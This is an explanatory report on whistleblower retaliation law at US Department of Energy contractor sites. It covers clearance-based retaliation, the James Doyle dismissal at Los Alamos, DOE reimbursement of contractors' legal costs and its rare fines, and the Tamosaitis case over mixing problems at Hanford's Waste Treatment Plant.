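- a member of that committee's staff with the right security clearance
- DOE's Inspector General
- the Federal Bureau of Investigation
- any other part of the government that the Secretary of Energy has designated for that type of information

The list does not include the employer or an ordinary member of Congress who sits on unrelated committees. The employee must reasonably believe that the information gives "direct and specific evidence" of a violation of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or a false statement to Congress about an important fact. Danger to health or safety does not qualify by itself, so the engineer with the flawed component would need to show that it also involved a violation or gross mismanagement.

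The employee is responsible for getting guidance from the Inspector General before disclosing anything. The Inspector General must explain who can receive the information and how to protect it, help keep the employee's identity private, and coordinate with any other agency that produced the information. An employee who skips this step might still argue that the disclosure was protected, because the responsibility appears only in the statute's clause about notifying staff. But the disclosure must also follow the security guidance, which is hard for an employee who didn't ask for it.

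The law is much weaker on enforcement. An employee who faces retaliation complains to OHA's director, who investigates any complaint that is not frivolous and reports to the Secretary of Energy. If the Secretary finds retaliation, the Secretary must order the contractor to take "appropriate actions to abate" it. The statute sets no deadline for these steps and does not mention back pay. If the contractor disobeys the order, the Secretary may sue, but the statute gives the employee no right to sue.

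### Retaliation through a security clearance

Many jobs at DOE's weapons sites require a security clearance, so losing a clearance can end an employee's career without a formal dismissal. DOE decides who can hold a clearance, but the contractor can influence the decision by reporting concerns about an employee or by saying that the job no longer requires access to classified information.

The Supreme Court limited outside review of security clearance decisions in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a submarine base in Washington State. The Navy denied him a clearance, partly because of past criminal convictions, and then dismissed him because his job required one. The Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board could check whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had denied it and whether Egan could have moved to another post. But the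 Board could not decide whether the Navy was right to consider him a security risk, because that judgment belonged to the executive branch unless Congress specifically provided otherwise.

*Egan* concerned a federal employee, but courts have applied its reasoning more widely. Suppose DOE suspends an engineer's clearance a week after she reports falsified tests, and the contractor dismisses her because she can no longer enter her building. A court probably cannot decide whether DOE was right to suspend her clearance, but it may be able to ask whether the contractor kept other engineers who had no clearance. In *Zeinali v. Raytheon* (2011), a discrimination case against a defence contractor, the Ninth Circuit held that courts could consider that question.

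A contractor might also be liable for lying to DOE's security officials. In *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), a discrimination case against the FBI, the D.C. Circuit left room for a claim that colleagues had knowingly made false reports about an employee. It is less clear whether a contractor would be liable for an honest report made out of spite.

Under 10 CFR Part 710, an employee whose clearance DOE suspends can challenge the security concerns before an OHA judge. The judge considers whether the employee can be trusted with classified information. The hearing can lead to the return of the clearance, but not to back pay or a penalty for retaliation.

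A separate statute, 50 U.S.C. 3341(j), forbids federal officials to use clearance decisions to punish people for certain lawful disclosures, including reports to an Inspector General. It has covered contractor employees since 2018. An employee has 90 days to appeal within the agency, which must correct the harm if it finds retaliation. The employee can then ask for a review by a panel of inspectors general. The law does not let the employee challenge the merits of the clearance decision in court.

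### James Doyle's dismissal from Los Alamos

James Doyle, a political scientist, worked on nuclear non-proliferation at Los Alamos National Laboratory from 1997 until it dismissed him in July 2014. According to the Center for Public Integrity (2014), a non-profit news organisation, he said the laboratory had taken away his clearances and then his job because he had criticised US nuclear weapons policy in print.

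Doyle wrote the article, which argued for abolishing nuclear weapons, in his own time. Laboratory rules did not require him to submit it for review, but he did, and a classification official cleared it on 29 January 2013. The journal *Survival* put it online three days later. Within a week, the laboratory's chief classification officer, Daniel Gerth, ruled that the article contained classified information. The Center for Public Integrity reported that three trained reviewers had told Gerth they could find none. DOE's classification office and the State Department later agreed with Gerth.

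The laboratory suspended Doyle's main clearance for a month, put him on leave for a day without pay and cancelled his work travel. It also withdrew his access to intelligence about foreign nuclear programmes. He and the laboratory explained these events differently:

| Event | Doyle's account | The laboratory's account |
|---|---|---|
| Classification of the article | Officials misused secrecy rules to censor his views | The article contained classified information |
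| Suspended clearance and lost pay | Punishment for the article and for challenging its classification | He had at first refused to cooperate with investigators, who wanted to search his home computer |
| Withdrawn access to intelligence | Retaliation | His work no longer required it |
| Dismissal | Retaliation for refusing to support the laboratory's mission | Part of a programme of job cuts |

Doyle's lawyer, Mark Zaid, said that Doyle could have appealed if the laboratory had revoked his access to intelligence, but could not appeal its decision to stop sponsoring him. *Egan* should be less of an obstacle here, since a judge could ask whether Doyle's work had really changed without deciding whether he was a security risk. But Doyle would first have needed a valid whistleblower claim.

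Doyle's first Part 708 complaint, in November 2013, failed. The National Nuclear Security Administration dismissed it partly under the exclusion for classified information. On appeal, the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals held that the exclusion did not apply, because Doyle had published the information in a journal rather than disclosing it to a permitted recipient while reporting wrongdoing. The ruling helped him little, since Part 708 does not protect publication in a journal.

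Doyle had also told his managers that Gerth had misapplied the classification guidance. OHA ruled that this was a "debatable assertion" rather than a report of a substantial violation. It also found no abuse of authority, because deciding what was classified was Gerth's job. Zaid objected that misclassifying information clearly broke the rules. OHA's ruling is reasonable if Gerth made an honest mistake, but less so if he used secrecy to suppress an opinion, as Doyle alleged. Without an investigation or a hearing, Doyle had little chance to prove his allegation.

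An internal laboratory review found that both Doyle and the officials who thought the article was classified had followed the rules and acted in good faith. It called the confusion over classification "an unacceptable situation" but found no evidence that the officials had infringed Doyle's intellectual freedom.

Doyle had a stronger claim over his dismissal. He was dismissed two weeks after OHA rejected his appeal and one day after the Center for Public Integrity asked the National Nuclear Security Administration about the dispute. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Files Motion to Dismiss James Doyle Whistleblower Case*, a statement by a campaign group that supported him, says that he was one of only 14 people laid off in 2014 from a workforce of more than 10,000. Because Part 708 protects employees who take part in its proceedings, he could rely on his first complaint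 even though he had lost it.

Some evidence also supported the laboratory's explanation. Doyle's former supervisor, who described him as extremely knowledgeable and well respected, said funding for his expertise had been hard to find in recent years. That might not have been enough by itself, since the laboratory would also have had to explain why it chose Doyle when it laid off so few people.

The National Nuclear Security Administration accepted Doyle's second complaint in November 2014, and mediation began in January. *NNSA Accepts Second Whistleblower Claim From Laid-Off Los Alamos Analyst* (Jacobson, 2015) reports that he did not expect or want to return to the laboratory. He wanted 18 to 24 months of severance pay instead of the three and a half months the laboratory had offered.

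The head of the National Nuclear Security Administration had also asked the Inspector General to find out whether the laboratory had dismissed Doyle because of the article. Almost a year later, Doyle complained in a letter to the Secretary of Energy, *Doyle Whistleblower Case* (2015), that the Inspector General had not investigated. The laboratory's contractor had just asked OHA to dismiss his second complaint. It is unclear how that complaint ended or whether the Inspector General ever investigated.

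## Who pays the legal costs and when contractors are penalised

DOE often pays the legal bills of a contractor accused of retaliation, while the employee has to pay for a lawyer or go without one. DOE can refuse to cover these bills, fine the contractor or cut its fee, but it has seldom penalised a contractor for retaliation.

### Why DOE pays the contractor's lawyers

Under a cost-reimbursement contract, DOE repays the contractor for every cost of running the site that the contract and federal rules treat as "allowable". DOE also pays a fee, which is the contractor's profit. Reasonable legal costs are generally allowable, just as salaries are. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Followup Audit of the Department of Energy's Management of Contractor Fines, Penalties* (2016) reported that DOE repaid contractors more than $84 million in legal costs for all kinds of disputes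 from fiscal year 2009 to 2013.

By contrast, TFE, the company that dismissed Stephen Christopher, had a fixed-price contract and would normally have to pay its lawyers out of the agreed price.

The Government Accountability Office's *Whistleblower Protections Need Strengthening* (2016) looked at 30 Part 708 cases from some of DOE's largest sites. The employee did not appear to have a lawyer in 22 of them, while lawyers submitted the contractor's response in 26. The sample is too small to represent all of DOE. All ten contractors that GAO interviewed used lawyers for these cases, and one brought its general counsel even to informal mediation meetings. A DOE official said that most employees' lawyers work for a share of any money won, which helps an employee only if the case looks likely to win money.

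DOE can also provisionally reimburse a contractor's legal costs during a case, and officials told GAO that they usually do. The contractor can then keep fighting for years without spending much of its own money.

### What DOE will and will not repay

The Department of Energy's *Costs related to legal and other proceedings* sets the general rule for contracts worth more than $5 million. The contracting officer, the DOE official who administers the contract, decides case by case whether to allow the costs of defending, settling or losing a whistleblower case. The contractor must record these costs separately, including its staff lawyers' time.

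The *Energy Policy Act of 2005* set a firmer limit. It bars DOE from repaying legal fees that a contractor incurs after losing on the merits before OHA's director, a Labor Department judge or a court, unless a contract older than the law requires repayment. The law does not bar repayment of earlier fees, so a contractor that loses to an OHA judge and appeals to the director could still recover its fees for both stages if the contracting officer agrees. Under Section 211, the limit applies as soon as the Labor Department judge rules against the contractor, so the contractor has to pay for its own appeal.

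In August 2016 DOE told its contracting officers how to apply these rules. Its guidance, the Department of Energy's *Provisional Reimbursement and Allowability of Costs Associated with Whistleblower Actions* (2016), is stricter for Section 4712 than for the other routes:

| Stage or outcome | Part 708 and Section 211 | Section 4712 |
|---|---|---|
| Case still going on | DOE may pay provisionally | DOE should generally not pay, unless this serves the government's interests and the contractor guarantees repayment |
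| Contractor loses | No fees from after the adverse decision; other costs case by case | Nothing, if the contractor must pay a penalty or take corrective action |
| Contractor settles | Nothing, if it more likely than not broke the law or policy against retaliation | Up to 80 percent, and only if the employee had "very little likelihood" of winning |
| Contractor loses, then wins on appeal | DOE may repay, depending on why it won | DOE may repay, depending on why it won |

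The last row matters because a contractor can win an appeal without disproving retaliation. For example, if a court dismisses a case because the employee sued too late, the contracting officer can still give weight to the original finding of retaliation.

Even a contractor that wins from the start cannot count on repayment. DOE's general counsel's office stressed this when it announced the guidance, according to FEDweek, a news service for federal employees. The contractor might, for instance, have spent an unreasonable amount on lawyers. The guidance also asks contractors with large contracts to give DOE a staffing and budget plan for every whistleblower case. Normally they need one only if they expect legal costs above $100,000.

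### An example using Christopher's award

Suppose a contractor with a cost-reimbursement contract owed an employee $185,819, the sum OHA awarded Christopher, and had spent an assumed $100,000 on its own defence. Its total bill would be $285,819.

If the contractor had lost under Section 4712, as TFE did, DOE would repay none of this. If it had settled for the same amount, DOE could repay up to $228,655, leaving the contractor to pay at least $57,164. But the contracting officer would first have to find that the employee had very little chance of winning, and that finding would be hard to justify on evidence like Christopher's.

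Suppose the evidence is weaker, and the contracting officer thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the contractor retaliated. If the employee had complained under Part 708, DOE could repay the whole $285,819, because retaliation is less likely than not, but under Section 4712 it could not repay any of it, because a 40 percent chance is more than "very little". Contractors that refused to add the Section 4712 clause to their contracts, as Bechtel did at Hanford, therefore also avoided the stricter cost rules.

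If Christopher had lost, nobody would have reimbursed him for his $44,376 in legal fees, though he might have owed less if his lawyer was working for a share of the winnings.

### Settlements that DOE did not review

These limits have no effect if DOE reimburses contractors without checking their costs. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General examined 46 settlements by six contractors and found no documented review of the costs for 36 of them. Three of the 36 were whistleblower cases, for which DOE had reimbursed more than $1.8 million. In one, a tribunal had already ruled for the employee and awarded damages. The employee later failed to get another job at a DOE site, partly because of the whistleblower complaint.

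DOE's lawyers said field offices often considered the costs before a settlement, so a review afterwards would duplicate that work. The Inspector General agreed this could sometimes be true, but pointed out that new facts can emerge later. One field office had reviewed ten settlements and saved DOE more than $1 million. Five of those reviews took place after the settlement and led DOE to reject $278,000 in costs.

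The watchdog group POGO's *Why is DOE Still Funding Fights against Whistleblowers?* used the audit to argue that DOE "indiscriminately" repaid contractors that had broken the law, and cited a total of $62 million in legal fees. But that figure covers all 36 unreviewed settlements, and most of the money went to settlement payments rather than lawyers. About $59 million concerned matters such as intellectual property and union grievances, while whistleblower cases accounted for roughly 3 percent of the total.

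### The arguments over repayment

DOE's guidance gives the best case for reimbursing contractors for some settlements. A contractor that may have done nothing wrong could still lose before a jury, so settling may be the sensible choice. If DOE never reimbursed settlements, contractors might fight more cases to the end, which would also hurt employees who need money soon.

In 2009 a federal appeals court ruled in *Tecom*, a discrimination case, that the government should repay a contractor's settlement costs only if the employee had very little chance of success. Several of DOE's operating contractors argued that this limit, which applies to other government contractors, did not apply to them. DOE's lawyers concluded in 2012 that it did, but did not issue guidance until 2014.

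Critics reply that repayment encourages contractors to drag out cases against people who cannot afford to continue. Senator Ed Markey, who sponsored the 2005 limit, complained to DOE in 2016 that it was still paying the legal costs of contractors at fault. The 2016 House committee report *Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act* describes a bill that would have barred any repayment of contractors' legal fees for defending against reprisal claims.

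A complete ban on repayment would be hard on a contractor facing a baseless complaint. The Section 4712 rule seems a better compromise because it allows some repayment when a complaint was very weak. Its main weakness is that it relies on contracting officers to judge each case properly, and the Inspector General's audit gives some reason to doubt that they will.

Contractors do not always seek reimbursement for their legal costs. Savannah River Nuclear Solutions told the Center for Public Integrity in 2016 that it was paying for its own defence against Sandra Black, the former head of its employee concerns programme, who said the company had fired her for doing her job.

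### Fines for retaliation over nuclear safety

DOE can fine a contractor for retaliating against employees who raise concerns about nuclear safety (10 CFR Part 820) or worker safety (10 CFR Part 851). Under both rules, DOE can fine only indemnified contractors and, at least under Part 820, their subcontractors and suppliers.

DOE announced in 1992 that retaliation over nuclear safety concerns could violate its nuclear safety rules, and it acted on that policy in 2005 and 2008. But in 2013, DOE officials decided they could not enforce the policy because the department had never put it through formal rulemaking. They did not explain to GAO why they had previously thought it was enforceable.

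GAO's audit seems to have hurried DOE into fixing this. When the audit came out in July 2016, DOE's tentative target for proposing a new rule was December 2017. DOE instead published the proposal on 12 August 2016 and completed the rule on 27 December. The Department of Energy's *Procedural Rules for DOE Nuclear Activities* (2016) adds Part 708's ban on retaliation to the nuclear safety requirements that DOE can enforce with fines, as long as the case concerns nuclear safety.

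In January 2017, under the new administration, DOE temporarily suspended the rule, according to a notice also titled *Procedural Rules for DOE Nuclear Activities* (2017). In December 2019 Congress gave the fines a firmer legal basis by adding retaliation to the statute that authorises them. Under the U.S. Code, DOE can impose up to $100,000 for each violation, before adjustment for inflation, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation.

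The limit is lower for non-profit contractors, which include some of the universities that run laboratories. DOE cannot fine them more than the fees they receive under the contract in one year. Read literally, this means a non-profit contractor that receives no fee would pay no fine. The current law is still stricter than the one before 2005, which completely exempted several laboratory operators, including the University of California at Los Alamos.

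The 2019 change would matter more if DOE let Part 708 expire. The 2016 rule penalises violations of Part 708, so it would refer to a ban that no longer existed. The statute also allows fines for violations of Section 211 or Section 4712 that involve nuclear safety, but DOE would probably need to rewrite its rule to impose them.

### Why fines come late

Under the 2016 rule, DOE's Office of Enforcement must wait 180 days after the alleged retaliation before it investigates. If the employee brings a case, the office must stop until 60 days after a final decision. This prevents two parts of the government from investigating the same facts and reaching different conclusions, but the delay can be long. TFE dismissed Christopher in January 2020, and OHA decided his case in September 2026. If he had reported a nuclear safety problem, DOE could not have resumed action over the retaliation until November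 2026 at the earliest.

The office can sometimes act without a ruling, such as when a court dismisses a complaint on procedural grounds or the employee never filed one. One commenter on the rule wanted DOE to presume there had been no retaliation unless someone had filed a complaint. DOE refused because employees may have many reasons for not filing.

Another commenter argued that a fine would punish a contractor twice if the Labor Department had already ordered it to compensate the employee. DOE replied that compensation repairs the harm to one person, while a fine is meant to deter the contractor from retaliating again. That is a good answer, particularly since DOE may have repaid part of the contractor's costs in the Labor Department case. The employee gains nothing directly from the fine, because the Office of Enforcement cannot order compensation.

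### Worker safety fines and fee cuts

Part 851 gives DOE similar powers when an employee reports an ordinary workplace hazard, such as a faulty ladder. According to the Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2020 Enforcement Activities Overview* (2020), DOE can respond to a worker safety violation with a fine or a cut in the contractor's fee, but not both. The nuclear safety rules do not forbid both, though DOE considers any fee cut before imposing a fine.

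A fee cut can be larger than a fine and quicker to impose. In 2020, the National Nuclear Security Administration withheld about $800,000 in fees from the operator of the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee over failures to prevent dangerous build-ups of nuclear material. It then did not fine the operator, partly because it had already cut the fee. The case did not involve retaliation, but it shows that DOE is willing to cut a contractor's fee when it considers a problem serious.

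DOE officials have been more reluctant to penalise contractors for how they treat their staff. One contracting officer told GAO that DOE manages the contractor, not the contractor's employees, and so relies on the contractor to deal with retaliation until there is a lawsuit. This is partly reasonable, because cutting the fee over an unproven complaint might punish an innocent company. But this approach does nothing to offset the pressure to meet a schedule. In 2016, the Center for Public Integrity reported that Senator Claire McCaskill suspected contractors of suppressing dissent to protect their bonuses.

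### Disallowed costs and termination under Part 708

Section 708.38 of Part 708 allows, but does not require, DOE to refuse to pay certain costs or to terminate the contract for default after a decision against the contractor. Terminating a laboratory's operating contract over one employee's case would disrupt the work of thousands of others, so the threat of termination is not very credible. It is unclear whether DOE has ever terminated a contract over retaliation.

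An employee cannot make DOE use these powers. In *Cornett v. Department of Energy* (1998), a whistleblower who had won $300,000 from a contractor asked a federal court to order DOE to enforce the award. The court called Part 708 a "mere milquetoast of a regulation" but dismissed the case because Part 708 did not require DOE to act. DOE revised Part 708 the following year but, according to GAO, did not fix the problem. Under Section 4712, by contrast, an employee can sue the contractor to enforce an order.

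### How often DOE has penalised retaliation

GAO reported in 2016 that DOE had issued two violation notices for retaliation in 20 years. The Center for Public Integrity, citing the same audit, said DOE had punished contractors three times, but that count includes a warning letter that carried no fine.

| Year | What DOE did | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Enforcement letter to the operator of the Savannah River Site | The company reported that it had dismissed an employee who raised safety issues, and had since reinstated the employee |
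| 2005 | Violation notice | OHA had found retaliation over nuclear safety |
| 2008 | Violation notice | OHA had found retaliation over nuclear safety |
| 2017 | Preliminary violation notice to Savannah River Nuclear Solutions, with a proposed fine of $320,000 | OHA had found retaliation under Section 4712, and the employee had raised a worker safety concern |

The Department of Energy (2017) proposed a higher fine than usual in the last case because senior managers had taken part in the retaliation. It is unclear whether the company paid the full amount.

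The 2017 case is the only retaliation case listed between August 2017 and January 2019 in the Department of Energy's *Notices of Violation*. None of DOE's six enforcement outcomes in fiscal year 2020 involved retaliation. DOE may have issued more notices or letters about retaliation since then, so the total of three violation notices and one letter is a minimum.

DOE would attribute the low numbers to how few cases are proven. When it issued the 2016 rule, it said it did not expect more enforcement, given past trends in substantiated cases. Its general counsel had written in an announcement, quoted in Government Executive (2016), that DOE already had "robust procedures" for investigating complaints. The Los Alamos Daily Post's *DOE Announces Spirit of Concern for Whistleblowers* described DOE's response as hardly matching the scale of the problem.

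DOE's explanation is only partly convincing, because the number of proven cases depends on how many cases settle. OSHA's Section 211 figures show far more settlements than findings for employees. Contractors often settle without admitting wrongdoing, and Office of Enforcement officials told GAO that they might never hear of the alleged retaliation. A contractor can therefore avoid a fine by settling, and may then ask DOE to reimburse the settlement.

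The office had also failed to look for cases that employees won elsewhere. It did not routinely ask the Labor Department about complaints against DOE contractors, and its officials knew of no state or federal court rulings. The office has since changed its procedures, according to the Government Accountability Office, and must now check both sources every quarter.

Addam Pack's case could show whether DOE has become more willing to penalise contractors. His reports about respirators and noise concerned worker safety, so DOE could consider a fine under Part 851 if its indemnity covers Kiewit. DOE would normally wait until the ruling against Kiewit was final and any appeals had ended.

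## Retaliation cases at Hanford

Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington State, has produced some of the best-documented retaliation disputes in DOE's cleanup programme. Several employees won large sums, but the cases took three to eleven years. The largest payment came under a law against defrauding the government rather than one against retaliation.

### The tank waste and the glass plant

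Hanford's reactors made plutonium for nuclear weapons for more than 40 years and left about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in underground tanks. In *Tamosaitis v. URS, Inc.*, Judge Marsha Berzon (2014) cited estimates that a million gallons had leaked and that the groundwater under 85 square miles was polluted. Some of the waste is a sludge as thick as peanut butter that could give a person nearby a lethal dose of radiation within minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times (2015).

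DOE wants to turn much of this waste into glass. Bechtel National began building the Waste Treatment Plant for this purpose in 2001 (ExchangeMonitor, *Morning Briefing*, 2019). The plant melts the waste together with glass-forming materials and pours the mixture into steel containers. Once the mixture has cooled and hardened, the radioactive material can no longer leak into the soil.

In the original design, all the waste first had to pass through a pretreatment building, which would separate the most radioactive part from the rest. Some equipment there had to work for 40 years without maintenance, because the radiation would keep people out. The designers therefore chose pulse jet mixers, which have no moving parts inside the tank. Each one stirs the tank by sucking liquid into a tube and shooting it back out with compressed air.

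If the jets are too weak, heavy particles settle on the bottom. Enough plutonium in one place could start a nuclear chain reaction, known as a criticality accident. Settled waste can also trap hydrogen, which may ignite. Either problem would be very hard to fix once radioactive waste had entered the tanks.

### The deadline for the mixing problem

Walter Tamosaitis, who had moved to Hanford in 2003, managed research and technology at the plant for URS Energy & Construction, Bechtel's subcontractor. He led a study that identified 28 technical issues with the plant. By October 2009 the project had closed all of them except the mixing problem.

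Tamosaitis wanted until September 2010 to resolve the issue, but Bechtel wanted to finish by June. DOE had made part of Bechtel's fee depend on closing the issue by 30 June. Berzon put that part of the fee at $6 million, while the Washington State appeals judge Korsmo (2014), in *Tamosaitis v. Bechtel National, Inc.*, put it at about $5 million. Bechtel also hoped that meeting the deadline would persuade Congress to give the plant another $50 million.

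That spring, outside engineers found a flaw in the tests meant to show that the mixers would work. Tamosaitis and several other engineers agreed and called for more testing, which would have made Bechtel miss the deadline. Korsmo wrote that Frank Russo, Bechtel's project director, looked for experts with a different view and tried to get some of the dissenters to retract theirs. Bechtel declared the issue closed on 30 June.

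Tamosaitis kept objecting. He took a list of 50 safety and environmental concerns to a project meeting on 1 July and sent it to Bill Gay, a URS manager. He also emailed consultants who had supported him, hoping they would oppose the closure.

His email to the consultants reached an outside scientific group that advised Bechtel on the mixing problem. Its director thought Tamosaitis had disparaged the group and misrepresented its position. This gave the contractors another explanation for what happened next, namely that he had offended an important adviser after months of poor relations with Bechtel's managers.

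Other emails from the same day are more damaging to the contractors. A DOE official wrote that Tamosaitis did not speak for the department and that Bechtel could use the message to "accelerate staffing changes". Russo forwarded the official's email to Gay with the words "Walt is killing us", and told him to move Tamosaitis to the corporate office that day. Gay replied that Tamosaitis would be gone the next day.

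On 2 July a URS manager took Tamosaitis's badge and phone and told him to leave the site immediately. URS moved him to a basement office in Richland, the nearest city. He had supervised a $500 million programme and 15 to 50 employees, and now supervised nobody. URS offered him other jobs, but they required him to relocate, and the main one was abroad.

URS kept paying his salary but later stopped his annual bonus, worth between $30,000 and $100,000. One court dated this to the start of 2012 and the other to early 2013. URS ended his employment in October 2013.

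### One removal, several claims

Tamosaitis could not bring all his claims in one place, because Bechtel, which had asked for his removal, was not his employer.

| Where he went | Against whom | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Nobody, since he was reporting safety concerns | 16 July 2010 | An investigation and a formal recommendation to DOE |
| Department of Labor, under Section 211 | URS, and for a time DOE and Bechtel | 30 July 2010 | No decision within a year, so he moved to federal court |
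| State court | Bechtel and two of its managers | A few months after his removal | He lost, and lost his appeal on 1 July 2014 |
| Federal court, under Section 211 | URS, its parent company and DOE | 9 November 2011 | The trial judge ruled against him, the Ninth Circuit revived the claim against URS, and the company settled |

In the state case, Tamosaitis argued that Bechtel had unlawfully interfered with his employment. Korsmo held that such a claim requires a financial loss, and URS had moved Tamosaitis without cutting his pay. Harm to his health and reputation was not enough by itself. He had also lost some books when the companies barred him from his old office, but the court held that this loss had nothing to do with the terms of his employment.

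URS dismissed him while the appeal was pending, which caused him an obvious financial loss. The court refused to consider the dismissal because he had asked to add the evidence in a brief instead of in a separate motion. A contractor can therefore avoid this kind of state claim by taking away an employee's work while continuing to pay the full salary, at least for a time.

### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

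The federal trial judge threw out the whole case in 2012. The Ninth Circuit revived part of it on 7 November 2014. In March 2015 the court made small changes to its opinion and denied a rehearing, so writers often date the ruling to 2015.

The court first considered whom Tamosaitis could sue. An employee must wait one year before taking a Section 211 claim to federal court. Berzon held that this year runs separately for each employer accused, because each needs a chance to answer the complaint.

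Tamosaitis did not name DOE in his Labor Department complaint until 15 December 2010. He told the Labor Department in September 2011 that he was taking his case to federal court, and he sued in November. The court dismissed the claim against DOE because it had been pending for less than a year. He might have lost this claim anyway, since other courts and the Labor Department have treated federal agencies as immune from Section 211 claims.

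His first complaint also misnamed his employer as "URS, Inc." instead of URS Energy & Construction. The court excused this because the right company had known the complaint was meant for it and had sent the Labor Department an 18-page defence. But the court dismissed the parent company, URS Corporation, from the case because he had not properly named it.

It is safer for employees of DOE subcontractors to name every potentially responsible company in their first complaint. An employee who adds a company eight months later may have to wait another year before suing it.

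URS's main defence was that Bechtel had made the decision. The subcontract let Bechtel demand the removal of any employee who was incompetent, careless or "otherwise objectionable", and URS said it had to comply. The trial judge had agreed that Bechtel alone was responsible.

Berzon disagreed. An employer that punishes an employee to please a customer is liable if it knows the customer is retaliating. She read "otherwise objectionable" as referring to the quality of someone's work, which did not let Bechtel demand an unlawful removal. Gay had also admitted that he would not have immediately obeyed an order to transfer a woman if he knew the motive was sexual. A jury could conclude from this that URS had some choice.

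This part of the ruling matters at DOE sites because almost every employer there has a powerful customer. A small electrical firm may feel it has to remove a worker the operating contractor dislikes. After *Tamosaitis*, the firm has a legal reason to refuse, but it still risks losing the contract.

Berzon also did not require the employee to prove that the employer felt any hostility, and the Supreme Court took the same position nine years later in *Murray v. UBS*.

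Finally, the court held that Tamosaitis had a right to a jury trial. Section 211 does not mention juries, so the court relied on the Seventh Amendment, which preserves jury trials in the kinds of civil cases that juries traditionally decided. It compared his claim to an ordinary suit for wrongful dismissal. He also sought compensation for distress and a damaged reputation, which juries have long awarded. An employer facing such a claim can also ask for a jury.

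URS asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but no judge requested a vote, according to the amended opinion in *Tamosaitis v. URS Inc* (2014). *Appeals Court Declines to Review Jury Trial Decision in Tamosaitis Case* (Fletcher, 2015) reports that, according to Tamosaitis's lawyer, no appeals court had confirmed the right to a jury under Section 211 before.

The ruling binds federal trial courts in Washington, Idaho, California and Nevada, which all have major DOE sites. Courts that hear cases from Los Alamos, Oak Ridge or Savannah River can follow it but do not have to.

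### The settlement

The Ninth Circuit had decided only that a jury could find for Tamosaitis, and the case never went to trial. He settled for $4.1 million on 12 August 2015, just over five years after his removal and less than a year before the trial date. The Los Angeles Times called the settlement one of the largest known payments to a whistleblower in DOE's nuclear cleanup programme.

AECOM, the engineering firm that bought URS in 2014, said it settled to avoid the cost and distraction of a trial. It "strongly disagrees that it retaliated against him in any manner", according to ExchangeMonitor's *Hanford Whistleblower Agrees to $4.1 Million Settlement* (2015). Bechtel also denied retaliation.

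The emails would have been difficult for URS to explain at trial. They linked his objections to his removal within a day, and URS would have needed clear and convincing evidence that it would have moved him anyway. Still, a company can sensibly settle a case it expects to win, especially when it faces a jury and a claim for several years of lost earnings. It is unclear whether DOE reimbursed URS for any of the $4.1 million.

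### What the Safety Board found

The Safety Board investigated whether the plant's managers discouraged people from raising safety problems. It did not try to decide whether URS had retaliated. Its staff interviewed 45 witnesses and examined more than 30,000 pages of documents between July 2010 and May 2011.

On 9 June 2011, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board sent DOE its Recommendation 2011-1, *Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant*. The Board concluded that the plant had a chilled work environment, in which staff hold back concerns because they expect to be punished. It blamed both DOE and the contractors.

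The Safety Board found that the project already knew about the technical issues in Tamosaitis's letter and was tracking them. This finding helps the contractors because it means he had not exposed a hidden defect. But the Board also found that his abrupt removal had sent a strong message to everyone else. Many employees saw his basement cubicle as a constant reminder of what happened to people who raised expensive problems.

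Several witnesses said raising issues that added cost or delay would hurt a person's career. One senior safety expert expected to be the next to go. Another expert said employees did not use DOE's local employee concerns programme because they thought its staff would "bury issues".

The most useful evidence concerns three particular episodes, because they show how reluctance to hear bad news could affect the design.

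After an accident at Hanford, some airborne radioactive particles would fall to the ground before the wind carried them off the site. The faster engineers assume the particles fall, the smaller the dose they predict for people living nearby. DOE's standard assumption was that they fall at 1.0 centimetre per second. A Bechtel study in July 2009 found that the right figure for Hanford was between 0.1 and 0.3, and a consultant whom DOE hired in 2010 reached the same result. Two senior DOE officials testified that nobody had shared the Bechtel study with them.

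At a public hearing in October 2010, the Safety Board asked a nuclear safety specialist about this assumption. The specialist would not defend DOE's figure. At a meeting afterwards, senior DOE managers verbally rebuked the specialist, who reported feeling pressured to change the testimony.

The plant's criticality analysis assumed that plutonium oxide particles in the waste were no larger than 10 microns. In August 2010, the project received a report that found they could be larger. The project did not act on the report until February 2011, when it realised that it might no longer be able to rule out a criticality accident. The contractor running Hanford's tanks then stopped work on the affected tanks.

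The Safety Board asked the Secretary of Energy to take personal charge of improving the plant's safety culture, check whether other sites had the same problem, and review how Tamosaitis's treatment was affecting his colleagues.

### DOE's disagreement

In a letter of 30 June, the Department of Energy (2011) accepted the recommendations but disputed many of the findings. Its own safety office had interviewed more than 250 employees in 2010. Some had lost confidence in their managers or feared retaliation, but most had not. DOE's lawyers also found no evidence that anyone had knowingly suppressed a technical report.

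DOE's complaint about the Safety Board's evidence was fair. The evidence was not public, so the department could not check what the witnesses had said or whether they had misunderstood events. It had asked for the full record on 22 June.

But DOE's own evidence had a serious weakness because managers had escorted employees to the interviews, and someone who is afraid of a manager is unlikely to say so with the manager waiting outside. The two sets of findings are also easier to reconcile than either side suggested. Most of the plant's staff may have felt free to speak because they never had to tell anyone that a design would not work, while the Safety Board was more interested in the few who had to.

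DOE also changed the third recommendation. The Safety Board had asked it to review the effects of Tamosaitis's removal, but DOE promised instead to support the Labor Department's investigation of his claim. DOE had asked its Inspector General to examine the alleged retaliation, but the Inspector General declined because the Labor Department was already examining it.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2011) objected on 12 August that it could not easily judge a response that accepted its advice while rejecting the reasons for it. It also explained that how Tamosaitis's removal affected other employees was a separate question from whether he had a valid legal claim.

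The Department of Energy (2011) conceded on 19 September that public comments, and what employees had told its deputy secretary at Hanford, showed it had more work to do. It agreed that perceptions of the case could affect safety whether or not the claim was true. But it promised only to take "the power of perceptions" into account, and did not clearly commit to reviewing how Tamosaitis had been treated.

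### Eight years of follow-up

Reviewers repeatedly reached different conclusions about the plant. In November 2011, a team found no widespread evidence of a chilled atmosphere. The Hanford Advisory Board (2012), which advises DOE on the cleanup, noted that Bechtel had chosen and paid for this review. The board was also alarmed that DOE managers had initially cited the site's low injury rate as proof of a good safety culture. The injury rate is a poor measure of whether an engineer can safely question the design of a plant that has not opened.

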